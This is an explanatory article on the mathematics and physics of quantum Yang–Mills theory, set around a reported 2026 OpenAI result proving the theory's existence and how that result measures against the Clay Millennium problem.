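# OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and its results on quantum chromodynamics

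## Yang–Mills theory and what it means for a quantum field theory to exist

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional space-time (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The announcement also included claims about the strong nuclear force and the Standard Model of particle physics. Five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross checked the proof for the "pure" theory, which contains no matter particles. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to identify the constructed theory as Yang–Mills theory. They say the submission then passed stronger tests that they devised, and that they were releasing the rest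 of the material without assessing it.

Yang–Mills theory is a field theory of forces whose symmetry operations need not commute, meaning that applying two of them in a different order can give a different result. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote it down in 1954. It covers every fundamental force except gravity, with electromagnetism as the simplest case. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains why the theory's existence was still in question despite its success. Physicists calculate with well-tested approximations and computer simulations, but nobody had defined the underlying theory without approximations, using axioms they could prove it satisfies. Similarly, anyone can write down the terms of an infinite series, and the first few may give excellent numbers, but it takes a separate proof to show that the series has a sum.

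### Gauge fields and the 1954 proposal

In quantum mechanics an electron has a phase at each point of space-time, which we can picture as the hand of a clock. Only differences between the hands have physical meaning, so turning them all by the same angle has no measurable effect. Suppose we can choose the zero mark on each clock independently. Comparing the hands at two neighbouring points then requires knowing the offset between their zero marks. A gauge field is the collection of these offsets. In electromagnetism it is the potential $A_\mu(x)$, with one component for each of the four directions $\mu$ of space-time.

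If the offsets around a small closed loop add up to something other than zero, no resetting of the clocks can remove the discrepancy. The discrepancy per unit area is the electromagnetic field, which mathematicians call the curvature of $A$. The operations that reset the clocks form the gauge group, which for electromagnetism is U(1), the rotations of a circle. Turning a clock hand by 20 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as turning it by 50 and then by 20, so this group is commutative.

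Yang and Mills were thinking about protons and neutrons, which the nuclear force affects almost identically. Physicists already described them as two states of one particle, mixed by a group of rotations called SU(2). Yang and Mills proposed that one should be free to choose, separately at every point, which mixture to call "proton". The offsets between neighbouring points then become matrices, which generally do not commute. Rotations of a book do not generally commute either. A quarter-turn about a vertical axis followed by one about a horizontal axis leaves it in a different position than the same turns in the opposite order.

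The same recipe works for SU($N$), the group of $N \times N$ unitary matrices with determinant 1. It has $N^2-1$ independent directions, so the gauge field has three components for each direction of space-time when the group is SU(2), and eight when it is SU(3). Writing $a$ for the label of such a component, the curvature is

$$F^a_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A^a_\nu - \partial_\nu A^a_\mu + \sum_{b,c} f^{abc} A^b_\mu A^c_\nu .$$

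The first two terms are the same as in electromagnetism, repeated for each component. The numbers $f^{abc}$ measure how far the group's operations fail to commute, and they are zero for U(1).

A uniform potential shows what the extra term does. Suppose that in SU(2) Yang–Mills theory, component 1 of the potential has the constant value $c$ along the first direction of space-time, component 2 has the same value along the second, and everything else is zero. All derivatives vanish, so in electromagnetism a uniform potential would produce no field. Here the potential acts on itself through the extra term and produces a field $F^3_{12} = c^2$ in component 3, where the potential is zero.

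### The classical action

The dynamics of the theory follow from a single quantity, the action:

$$S(A) = \frac{1}{4g^2}\int d^4x \sum_{a}\sum_{\mu,\nu} F^a_{\mu\nu}F^a_{\mu\nu}.$$

The integral runs over all of space-time. The sums add up the squares of all the curvature's components, so $S$ is large when the field is strongly curved and zero when it has no curvature. The number $g$ is the coupling constant, which sets the strength of the interaction. This is the Euclidean form of the action, which treats time as a fourth direction of space. Jaffe and Witten give the same formula, apart from the normalization of the sum, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of a million-dollar prize problem about the theory.

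The classical fields are those for which small changes in $A$ leave $S$ unchanged to first order. For U(1), this condition gives Maxwell's equations in empty space. These equations are linear, so two beams of light pass through each other undisturbed. For a non-commuting group, squaring $F$ produces terms with three and four factors of $A$, so the equations are nonlinear and waves of the field scatter off one another. Jaffe and Witten note that only a few exact solutions are known.

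They also describe massless waves travelling at the speed of light. This was a serious problem in 1954, because massless waves carry forces over long distances and the nuclear forces have a very short range. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, Yang recalled in 2019 that the theory required charged particles without mass, which do not exist in nature. He and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was beautiful and partly because field theory was so poorly understood that a solution might turn up. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar results earlier but decided not to publish them.

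Physicists solved the problem of the unwanted massless waves differently for the two nuclear forces. In the theory of the weak force, an additional field, the Higgs field, removes them. For the strong force, physicists added no such field. They found that quantum Yang–Mills theory behaves very differently from the classical theory at long distances, so the classical waves are a poor guide to the quantum theory's particles.

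### The quantum theory as an average over fields

A classical theory picks out particular fields. The quantum theory takes an average over all conceivable fields, whether or not they solve the classical equations. For a measurable quantity $O$, such as the product of the field strengths at two points, one writes

$$\langle O \rangle = \frac{1}{Z}\int O(A)\, e^{-S(A)}\, \mathcal{D}A .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}A$ means integration over every component of the field at every point, and $Z$ is the same integral without $O$, so that the weights add up to one. Fields with little curvature get a large weight, and strongly curved fields get an exponentially small one. In ordinary space-time the weight would be an oscillating complex number. Physicists avoid that by making the time coordinate imaginary, which turns space-time into four-dimensional Euclidean space, where all directions are alike. The average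 then has the same form as one in statistical mechanics, with $S in place of energy divided by temperature. Jaffe and Witten credit this interpretation to Kurt Symanzik.

The formula is undefined as written, partly because of the symbol $\mathcal{D}A$. In $n$ dimensions, a cube of side 1 has volume 1, a cube of side ½ has volume $2^{-n}$, and a cube of side 2 has volume $2^n$. As $n$ goes to infinity, these volumes tend to 1, zero and infinity, so there is no sensible notion of uniform volume in infinite dimensions. A field has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so there is no uniform $\mathcal{D}A$ to multiply by the weight.

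Mathematicians can sometimes get around this by defining the weight and the volume together, as one probability distribution. They know how to do this when $S$ contains only squares of the field, because the distribution is then Gaussian, an infinite-dimensional bell curve. The resulting theory is called free because its particles never interact. But the typical fields in such a distribution are extremely rough. In four dimensions, the average of a free massless field over a ball of radius $r$ has a typical size proportional to $1/r$. This size grows without bound as the ball shrinks to a point, so the field has no value at a point. Products such as $A^b_\mu A^c_\nu$ at a single point, which Yang–Mills theory needs to define its curvature, therefore have no meaning either.

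Gauge symmetry introduces a further infinity. Every field has infinitely many equivalent versions, related by gauge transformations, and the formal integral counts them all. Textbook calculations deal with these problems one at a time, in an expansion in powers of $g$. The results agree very well with experiment, but the calculations do not define the integral. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) points out that defining such an integral involves many choices that physicists often leave implicit, so claims based on it need careful re-examination in each new application.

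### The lattice and its two limits

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson made the average finite without breaking the gauge symmetry. He replaced continuous space-time with a lattice, a four-dimensional grid of points with spacing $a$, inside a box of side $L$. Each link between neighbouring points carries one matrix $U$ from the gauge group, which plays the role of the offset between the two clocks. When the spacing is small, $U$ differs from the identity matrix by an amount proportional to $aA_\mu$.

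The curvature now comes from the smallest closed loop on the grid, a square of four links that physicists call a plaquette. Multiply the matrices in order around it, using the inverse where the path runs against a link's direction:

$$U_p = U_1 U_2 U_3^{-1} U_4^{-1}.$$

If $U_p$ is the identity, a traveller returns with the clock unchanged and the square has no curvature. Wilson's action adds up the deviations from that case:

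$$S_{\text{lattice}} = \frac{2N}{g^2}\sum_{p}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,U_p\right).$$

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Re takes its real part. The identity matrix has trace $N$, so the bracket is zero. A gauge transformation at any corner changes the individual matrices but not the trace, so the lattice action has exact gauge symmetry.

The lattice action approaches the classical action as $a$ becomes small. For small $a$, going around a plaquette in the directions $\mu$ and $\nu$ produces a rotation of size $a^2F_{\mu\nu}$. The real part of the trace has no first-order term in this rotation, and its second-order term makes the bracket equal to $\frac{a^4}{4N}\sum_a (F^a_{\mu\nu})^2$. Multiplying by $2N/g^2$ gives $\frac{a^4}{2g^2}\sum_a (F^a_{\mu\nu})^2$. The remaining factor of two arises because the sum over plaquettes counts each pair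 of directions once, while the classical formula counts it twice. Since $a^4$ is the volume of one cell, the sum over cells becomes the integral.

Everything in the average is now finite. A grid with 16 points along each side has 65,536 points and 262,144 links. SU(3) has eight parameters per link, so the average over fields is an ordinary integral over about two million variables. Each variable has a bounded range because the group SU(3) is bounded, and the weight never exceeds 1. The redundant copies of each field add up to a finite factor, which cancels against the same factor in $Z$. Simulations of the strong force estimate such integrals by random sampling.

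The lattice theory only approximates the theory that physicists want. It has a shortest distance, an outer edge, and no symmetry under rotations other than quarter-turns. To recover the full theory, physicists take the continuum limit, in which the spacing $a$ goes to zero, and the infinite-volume limit, in which the box size $L$ goes to infinity.

Taking the continuum limit requires changing $g$ as the lattice spacing $a$ shrinks. Suppose that, for some fixed $g$, fields more than ten links apart are practically independent. If $a$ shrinks while $g$ stays the same, those ten links cover a smaller and smaller physical distance, and in the limit the fields at any two distinct points are independent, which leaves nothing worth calling a theory. So $g$ must change in such a way that correlations stretch over more and more links and keep a fixed extent in physical units. The correlation functions,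 which are the averages of products of observables at several points, should then converge. To prove existence this way, one must show that they do converge, that the limit has the right symmetries, and that it describes an interacting theory, since a limit could exist but be free.

The infinite-volume limit raises a different difficulty. Mathematicians usually start with a four-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined, which has no edges or far-away regions. Jaffe and Witten thought that known methods could probably be extended to construct the theory there, but they saw no method for going from the torus to all of space.

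### From correlation functions to a quantum theory

If both limits exist, they give a collection of correlation functions on four-dimensional Euclidean space, where time is another direction like the rest. A quantum theory also needs a space of states, an energy operator, and the symmetries of special relativity. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader worked out conditions on the correlation functions that guarantee all three. The lecture notes *Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* (2024) list the conditions as regularity, Euclidean invariance, reflection positivity, symmetry and clustering.

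- **Regularity.** The correlation functions may blow up when two points meet, but only mildly enough that averaging them over small regions gives finite numbers. Their size must also stay under control as the number of points grows.
- **Euclidean invariance.** Shifting or rotating all the points together leaves the correlation functions unchanged.
- **Reflection positivity.** Take any quantity $F$ built from the fields at positive times. Let $\theta F$ be its mirror image at negative times, with complex numbers replaced by their conjugates. Then $\langle (\theta F)\, F\rangle$ is never negative.
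- **Symmetry.** The order in which one lists the points makes no difference. (For matter particles such as electrons, exchanging two of them changes the sign.)
- **Clustering.** When two groups of points move far apart, the correlation function approaches the product of the separate ones, so that distant events become independent.

Reflection positivity is the least intuitive of these, and it makes it possible to build the Hilbert space of quantum states. A Hilbert space is a vector space with lengths and angles, and in quantum mechanics squared lengths give probabilities. The construction starts with all the quantities $F$ that depend only on the fields at positive times, treats them as vectors, and defines the inner product of $F$ and $G$ as $\langle(\theta F)\,G\rangle$. Reflection positivity ensures that no vector has a negative squared length, which would amount to a negative probability.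 The construction then treats any vector of length zero as the zero vector and adds the missing limits of sequences to complete the Hilbert space.

The Hamiltonian, the operator for energy, comes from shifts in time. Shifting a quantity $F$ later by an amount $t$ turns one vector into another. Because the correlation functions do not change when everything shifts together, these operations combine like exponentials, and regularity ensures that they never lengthen a vector. They therefore have the form $e^{-tH}$, where $H$ has no negative energies. The constant function 1 does not change under shifts, so it has zero energy and is the vacuum. Clustering makes this vacuum unique. When time is made real again, rotations that mix time with space become the transformations between moving observers in special relativity.

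Wilson's lattice theory satisfies reflection positivity at every lattice spacing, and so does any limit of it, because a limit of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The grid breaks rotational symmetry, so a construction that starts from a lattice must prove that the symmetry is restored as the spacing goes to zero.

### The mass gap and quantum chromodynamics

The same construction shows how to read energies off a correlation function. Let $\varphi$ be an observable whose average is zero, and compare it with itself after a time $t$. Up to technicalities about continuous ranges of energy,

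$$\langle \varphi(0)\,\varphi(t)\rangle = \sum_{n} |c_n|^2\, e^{-E_n t},$$

where the sum runs over the states other than the vacuum, $E_n$ is the energy of each, and $c_n$ measures how strongly $\varphi$ produces it. At large $t$ the lowest energy dominates. If every state except the vacuum has an energy of at least $\Delta$, for some positive $\Delta$, the theory has a mass gap, and correlations then fall off at least as fast as $e^{-\Delta t}$. By Euclidean symmetry the same holds in every direction.

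A mass gap is a stronger property than clustering, because it requires correlations to decay exponentially with distance, while clustering only requires them to tend to zero. The free massless field satisfies all the axioms, yet its correlations fall only as the inverse square of the distance, and it has particles of arbitrarily low energy. A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists can therefore leave open whether it has a mass gap, which is why the prize problem requires proof of both.

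The gap matters because of the strong force. Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is SU(3) Yang–Mills theory with quarks added. *QCD Studies at the LHC* (2025) gives its full formula, which contains the squared curvature of the SU(3) field, whose particles are the gluons, and a term for the quarks' masses and their motion through that field. A further term, with a coefficient called θ, would make the strong force distinguish between a process and its mirror image, but experiments show that θ is zero or extremely small. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, describes the existence of the theory without quarks as a subproblem of OpenAI's larger claim.

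Jaffe and Witten write that QCD must have three properties that the classical theory lacks if it is to match experiments. A mass gap explains why the nuclear force has a short range. Confinement, meaning that quarks occur only in combinations such as protons, explains why nobody has seen a quark alone. The breaking of a symmetry between left-handed and right-handed quarks explains the behaviour of light particles called pions. Simulations strongly support all three properties, but the theory's existence does not by itself imply any of them.

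### Asymptotic freedom and the continuum limit

Physicists had good reason to expect the continuum limit to exist long before anyone proved it. In 1973 Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, found that the interaction in Yang–Mills theory becomes weaker at shorter distances. The three shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering this property, called asymptotic freedom.

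The coupling $g$ depends on distance because of quantum fluctuations. To move from a fine grid to a coarser one without changing the results, one averages over the fluctuations too small for the coarse grid. This changes the coefficient of the squared curvature, which is $1/g^2$ up to a constant. In electromagnetism, pairs of charged particles partly screen a charge, so it looks weaker from far away. Yang–Mills fields carry charge themselves, so they also do some screening, but their response to magnetic fields has the opposite effect and is twelve times as strong. The 11 in the formula below is the difference, twelve minus one.

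To the lowest order of approximation, which physicists call one loop, $1/g^2$ grows at a constant rate with the logarithm of $1/a$, and the rate for SU($N$) is $11N/24\pi^2$. Adding up the changes gives

$$\frac{1}{g^2} = \frac{11N}{24\pi^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant of integration with the units of an inverse length. For SU(3), set $N=3$. The factor in front is then $33/24\pi^2$, or about 0.139. Wilson's action for SU(3) contains the combination $6/g^2$, so multiply by 6:

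$$\frac{6}{g^2} \approx 0.836\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda}.$$

Each halving of the spacing adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the logarithm and therefore adds $0.836 \times 0.693 \approx 0.58$ to $6/g^2$, whatever the value of $\Lambda$. The numbers below start from $g^2 = 1$, which is in the range that simulations use.

| Halvings of the spacing | $6/g^2$ | $g^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.58 | 0.91 |
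| 10 | 11.8 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 63.9 | 0.094 |

The coupling goes to zero very slowly. Halving the grid spacing ten times makes the grid about a thousand times finer but only reduces $g^2$ by half. Adding quarks slows the decrease further, because quarks screen the color charge. With the six known kinds of quark, the 11 becomes 7 and the step falls from 0.58 to about 0.37. The step is still positive, so QCD is also asymptotically free, though it would not be with more than sixteen kinds of quark.

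The formula gives the rule that the continuum limit needed for changing $g$ along with $a$. It also suggests that the rule will work, because at short distances the theory is close to a free one, which mathematicians can define, and the corrections shrink as the grid gets finer. After $k$ halvings, $g^2$ is roughly $10/k$. Besides adding a constant to $1/g^2$, each halving changes it by an amount proportional to $g^2$ and by smaller amounts proportional to $g^4$ and higher powers. The sum of terms like $1/k$ over all halvings grows without limit, but physicists know the coefficient exactly and can build it into the rule. Terms like $1/k^2$ have a finite sum. Errors from the grid itself shrink much faster, by about a factor of four per halving. The predictions for any fixed physical distance should therefore approach definite values.

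If the coupling grew at short distances instead, as it does in electromagnetism, this reasoning would fail. The approximation would get worse with each refinement, and the formula would give an infinite coupling at some finite spacing. In two or three dimensions, $g^2$ has units, and the effective strength of the interaction falls in proportion to a power of the spacing, even without quantum effects. In four dimensions, $g$ is a pure number and the classical action is the same at every scale, so the coupling falls only through quantum effects, and only logarithmically.

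None of this is a proof, because the one-loop formula describes only small fluctuations around zero field, and the average also includes large ones. Solving the formula for the spacing gives $a\Lambda = e^{-7.18/g^2}$, so the number of grid points in a box of fixed size grows like $e^{28.7/g^2}$. With that many points, a fluctuation that is exponentially unlikely at any particular place can still happen somewhere. A rigorous construction has to control those places separately, and an expansion in powers of $g$ does not help with that.

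Asymptotic freedom also doesn't help with large distances. In the table, the coupling grows as the grid gets coarser, until the formula breaks down near a spacing of $1/\Lambda$. The mass gap is a property of the theory at those distances. Since pure Yang–Mills theory has no other scale, a gap would have to be a fixed number times $\Lambda$, and so proportional to $e^{-7.18/g^2}/a$. Every coefficient in the expansion of that exponential in powers of $g$ around zero vanishes, so the usual expansion would not show a gap at any order.

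A theory's behavior at short distances can be used to check which theory someone has constructed. The axioms are not enough for this, because many theories satisfy them. For example, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that a free field with mass, which is unrelated to Yang–Mills theory, satisfies a version of the axioms in four dimensions. Jaffe and Witten therefore also require the theory to have observables that correspond to the gauge-invariant combinations of the curvature and its derivatives. At short distances, the correlation functions of these observables must agree with the predictions of asymptotic freedom.

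## What the Clay Millennium problem asks and how much of it existence settles

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced seven prize problems in Paris on 24 May 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the volume containing the official descriptions, sets no time limit for solving them. The Yang–Mills problem takes Jaffe and Witten only two sentences to state. A solver must take an arbitrary compact simple gauge group and prove that it has a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory on four-dimensional space-time, with a mass gap. The theory must also satisfy axioms at least as strong as the standard ones. (Jaffe later sat on the committee that reviewed OpenAI's proof.)

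### Every compact simple gauge group

A group is compact if its operations form a closed and bounded set. The rotations of a circle are a compact group, unlike the shifts along an infinite line. Compactness makes the Yang–Mills action a sum of squares. For a simple group that is not compact, such as the Lorentz group of special relativity, some components of the curvature enter the action with a minus sign. The weight $e^{-S}$ then grows without bound for some fields, so the average over fields is undefined.

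A simple group does not commute and does not break up into smaller continuous groups. This rules out U(1), whose pure theory is electromagnetism without charges and therefore free. It also rules out products such as SU(2) × U(1), the group of the electroweak theory, but this leaves out no new theories, because the pure theory of a product is just the theories of its factors side by side.

That leaves three infinite families (the unitary groups SU($N$), the rotation groups SO($N$) and the symplectic groups Sp($N$)) and five exceptional groups. The largest exceptional group, E₈, has 248 independent directions, compared with eight for SU(3), the group of the strong force. So a proof for SU(3) alone would not be enough, though one argument might well cover all the groups. The one-loop formula for the coupling holds for each of them if we replace $N$ by another positive number, for example 4 for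 the smallest exceptional group, G₂, and 30 for E₈, so they are all asymptotically free.

### All of space-time, and more than a free theory

The theory has to live on the whole of four-dimensional space, so a construction on a torus does not count. In a footnote, Jaffe and Witten also say that they accept a compactness argument only if other methods establish the limit's properties, such as the axioms. Lattice averages of a bounded quantity always lie between fixed bounds, so compactness guarantees that some subsequence of them converges as the grid gets finer, just as the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has one subsequence that converges to 1 and another that converges to −1. But compactness does not determine what the limit is like, and it would apply equally well to the useless limit that results from keeping $g$ fixed while the spacing shrinks.

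According to SecurityLab's *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, OpenAI's work does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. Jaffe and Witten describe a simpler theory where uniqueness fails. It has a single field $\varphi$ in two dimensions, with a $\varphi^4$ term in its action. Each finite box has one solution, but at strong coupling two different theories emerge as the box grows. The field is mostly positive in one and mostly negative in the other. Both satisfy the axioms and have a mass gap. The Millennium problem does not require the theory to be unique, so existence can be proved without settling uniqueness. But this leaves open whether the same lattice theory could lead to several different vacuums.

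"Non-trivial" means that the theory is not equivalent to a free theory, which is a serious worry in four dimensions. The $\varphi^4$ theory exists and interacts in two and three dimensions, but in five or more its continuum limit is free however the couplings are adjusted. Jaffe and Witten had persuasive evidence but no complete proof that the limit is also free in four dimensions, the borderline case. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved it in 2021. The $\varphi^4$ theory lacks asymptotic freedom, which is one reason Jaffe and Witten considered Yang–Mills theory the natural candidate for a first interacting theory in four dimensions.

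### What makes the theory Yang–Mills

For the axioms, the description cites the Osterwalder–Schrader conditions and an older list by Lars Gårding and Arthur Wightman, which is stated directly in ordinary space-time. In the older list, fields are operators on a Hilbert space that carries the symmetries of special relativity. Energies are never negative, the vacuum is unique, and fields in two regions commute if no light signal can connect the regions. Neither list mentions a gauge group or a curvature. The SU(2) and SU(3) theories should both satisfy every axiom, so the axioms alone are not enough to distinguish them.

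Adding a requirement that the correlation functions are not Gaussian does not help much. Take a free field $\varphi$ and consider its square, with the infinite average subtracted. If $C(x,y)$ is the two-point function of $\varphi$, the three-point function of the square is

$$8\,C(x,y)\,C(y,z)\,C(z,x).$$

A Gaussian field with zero average has a three-point function of zero. The square of a free field satisfies the axioms and is not Gaussian, but the particles it describes never interact.

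Matching a single correlation function is not enough either. For any two-point function that the axioms allow, there is a Gaussian theory, called a generalized free field, with that two-point function. A theory in which nothing scatters can therefore reproduce the two-point function of a Yang–Mills observable exactly.

Jaffe and Witten's extra conditions are much harder to imitate. The local operators that correspond to gauge-invariant polynomials in the curvature must include a stress tensor, which measures the density and flow of energy and momentum, and which a generalized free field usually lacks. The theory must also have an operator product expansion. This is a rule for replacing two operators close together by a sum of single ones:

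$$O_i(x)\,O_j(0) \approx \sum_k C_{ijk}(x)\,O_k(0).$$

The coefficients $C_{ijk}(x)$ may blow up as $x$ goes to zero, but only in the way that asymptotic freedom predicts.

The simplest case shows how such a prediction separates Yang–Mills theory from a free one. Let $O$ be the sum of the squared components of the curvature, with its average subtracted. Each $F$ has the units of an inverse length squared, so in a free theory the two-point function of $O$ is a constant divided by $|x|^8$. In Yang–Mills theory the constant becomes a multiple of $g^4$, evaluated at the distance $|x|$. Inserting the one-loop formula gives

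$$\langle O(x)\,O(0)\rangle \propto \frac{1}{|x|^8\,\ln^2(1/|x|\Lambda)}.$$

When $|x|\Lambda$ falls from $1/100$ to $1/10{,}000$, the logarithm doubles, so the correlation function multiplied by $|x|^8$ drops to a quarter of its previous value. In the free theory, this product would not change.

Even the correspondence between polynomials and operators takes some care. On a lattice, the average of the squared curvature grows like $1/a^4$ as the spacing $a$ shrinks, and one has to subtract it. A product of three curvatures can also pick up a multiple of the squared curvature, with a coefficient that grows like $1/a^2$. Because of this mixing, Jaffe and Witten expect the polynomials up to a given dimension, taken together, to match the operators up to that dimension, and do not ask for one operator per polynomial.

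All of this is hard to state formally. Jaffe and Witten acknowledge that nobody had a precise definition of a four-dimensional quantum gauge theory when they wrote, and they leave the details of the short-distance behaviour to textbooks. A mathematician writing out all the Clay problems for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, found the others routine but got stuck on this one. He or she asked for help on the website PhysicsOverflow in *What is a precise mathematical statement of the Yang-Mills and mass gap*.

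### The mass gap

The official definition requires a positive gap $\Delta$ between the vacuum and every other state, and the largest such $\Delta$ must be finite. Otherwise, a theory with no states except the vacuum would qualify.

Physicists believe in the mass gap mainly because of simulations. They calculate the lowest energy from how quickly correlation functions decay on a lattice, then repeat the calculation on finer lattices. In pure SU(3) theory, the lightest particle is a glueball, which is made only of gluons and has a mass of about 1.7 GeV, nearly twice that of the proton. nLab, an online wiki for mathematics and physics, describes the open problem as demonstrating the gap theoretically rather than just by computer.

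The short range of the nuclear force is indirect evidence for a mass gap. The range of a force is roughly the inverse of the mass of the lightest particle that carries it. For the nuclear force that particle is the pion, whose mass of 140 MeV gives a range of about 1.4 femtometres, close to the size of a small nucleus. But pions contain quarks, and pure Yang–Mills theory has none. If the lightest quarks were massless, pions would be too, and QCD would have no gap even if the pure theory had one.

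Mathematicians can prove a gap on a lattice when the coupling is strong. Reservoir's *lgt* contains such a theorem, completed in May 2026 and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorem covers lattice theories with gauge group U($n$) in two or more dimensions. It requires the parameter $\beta$, which is proportional to $1/g^2$, to be below a bound that is at most $1/(32n)$. At such strong coupling the links are almost random, so correlations die out within a few steps. In the continuum limit, however, $\beta$ must grow without limit, and a gap at strong coupling does not guarantee one there. The theorem also covers $n = 1$, which is electromagnetism, where the four-dimensional lattice theory loses its gap at weak coupling and light is massless.

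An existence proof leaves the mass gap open, because a gap can disappear in the infinite-volume limit. In a periodic box of side $L$, the smallest energy of a moving massless particle is $2\pi/L$, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1. This energy is positive in every box but tends to zero as the box grows. Proving the mass gap therefore requires a positive lower bound that holds for boxes of every size. Jaffe and Witten saw no way to get one, and they expected that such a bound would have to come first and would then help to construct the infinite-volume theory. A uniform gap would also be a natural route to proving that the infinite-volume limit is unique, because it makes the influence of a box's distant edges decay exponentially.

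They do mention a possible origin for the gap, in the part of the action that is quartic in the potential. Take the uniform SU(2) potential again, but let the two components have different values $x$ and $y$. The curvature is then $xy$, and its square contributes $x^2y^2$ to the energy. If $x$ and $y$ can change with time, the energy has the form

$$H = p_x^2 + p_y^2 + x^2y^2,$$

where $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the momenta. A classical particle can escape along the $x$ axis, where the potential is zero. A quantum particle cannot, because the valley gets narrower as $x$ grows. At a fixed $x$, the motion in $y$ is that of a spring, whose lowest quantum energy is $|x|$. Using this bound for both directions gives

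$$H \ge \tfrac12\left(p_x^2 + p_y^2\right) + \tfrac12\left(|x| + |y|\right).$$

The right-hand side rises in every direction, so the particle is trapped and its energy levels are discrete. Barry Simon published proofs of this kind in 1983. But this model has only two variables, and nobody has extended the argument to the full theory, where the field has infinitely many.

### OpenAI's result against each clause

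The table compares these requirements with two accounts of the result for pure Yang–Mills theory, the committee's statement of 25 November and SecurityLab's report.

| Requirement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every compact simple gauge group | Not stated | Neither account names the groups |
| All of four-dimensional space-time | Met | The infinite-volume limit may not be unique |
| Standard axioms | Met | SecurityLab reports that the committee considers the existence half solved |
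| Non-trivial theory | Met | The committee accepts that the theory is Yang–Mills |
| Operators matching polynomials in the curvature | Not stated | The committee's statement does not list its tests |
| Stress tensor, product expansion and short-distance behaviour | Not stated | The committee's statement does not list its tests |
| Mass gap | Not met | SecurityLab reports that it remains open |

Douglas and colleagues say that the submission passed tests strong enough to identify the theory as Yang–Mills. At least some of the short-distance conditions therefore probably hold, but passing these tests does not establish every condition in the official description.

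OpenAI's claim about QCD would not fill any of the remaining gaps in the table, because Jaffe and Witten treat theories with additional fields as extensions of the problem. They also treat proofs of confinement and constructions on curved four-dimensional spaces as extensions.

### The prize

The mass-gap half of the problem was still open at the start of December 2026. Antipov's explainer *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, dated 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's AI had not proved the gap and that nobody had won the million-dollar prize. A proof of existence alone does not qualify for the prize.

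The Clay Mathematics Institute considers an award only after a proposed solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. Even a complete proof published in December 2026 could not win before December 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI said it would not claim the prize for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so it may not seek one for Yang–Mills either. The institute does not appear to have commented publicly on the Yang–Mills result.

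## Attempts to construct the theory before 2026

Mathematicians began building interacting quantum field theories rigorously in the 1960s and called the field constructive quantum field theory. Most of them made the average over fields finite with a cutoff such as a lattice, proved bounds independent of it, and then removed the cutoff. By early 2026 this work had produced complete theories in two and three dimensions, but no interacting theory in four.

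### Scalar fields in two and three dimensions

The early successes concerned the $\varphi^4$ theory, which has a single field $\varphi$ and a term $\lambda\varphi^4$ in its action. Even in two dimensions the field is too rough for $\varphi^4$ to make sense at a point. Suppose we discard all waves in $\varphi$ with a wavenumber above some cutoff $\kappa$. The average of $\varphi^2$ at a point is then a finite number $C$, which grows like $\ln\kappa$. The cure is to subtract the growing parts, replacing $\varphi^4$ by

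$$\varphi^4 - 6C\varphi^2 + 3C^2 = (\varphi^2 - 3C)^2 - 6C^2 .$$

Unlike $\varphi^4$, which is never negative, the new expression can be as low as $-6C^2$, so the weight $e^{-S}$ could become enormous for some fields. In 1966 Edward Nelson showed that those fields are too rare to matter, because the lowest value falls only like $-(\ln\kappa)^2$ and the probability of coming near it shrinks much faster than the weight grows.

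In three dimensions $C$ grows in proportion to $\kappa$ itself, and this subtraction is no longer enough. Jaffe and Witten list the further corrections, which include a $\varphi^2$ term proportional to $\lambda^2$ and a constant proportional to $\lambda^3$. James Glimm and Jaffe proved in 1973 that the energy is bounded below with these corrections. Joel Feldman and Konrad Osterwalder completed the construction for weak coupling in 1976, proving that the theory satisfies the axioms and has a mass gap.

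These papers used cluster expansions to reach infinite volume. A cluster expansion divides space into boxes and expresses the average as a sum over the ways the boxes can influence one another. The sum converges if that influence decays exponentially with distance. For scalar fields, a mass term can be included in the action to provide this decay, but the Yang–Mills action has no mass term, and gauge symmetry forbids adding one.

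When Jaffe and Witten wrote, they knew of only one interacting gauge theory that satisfied all the axioms, a two-dimensional electromagnetic field coupled to a charged scalar field. David Brydges, Jürg Fröhlich and Erhard Seiler had constructed it around 1980.

### Why the scalar theory fails in four dimensions

The obvious next step was $\varphi^4$ in four dimensions, but its continuum limit is free. *The work of Hugo Duminil-Copin* (2022) recounts that Aizenman and Fröhlich independently proved the limit is free in five or more dimensions in 1981 and 1982. The proof for four dimensions came almost forty years later.

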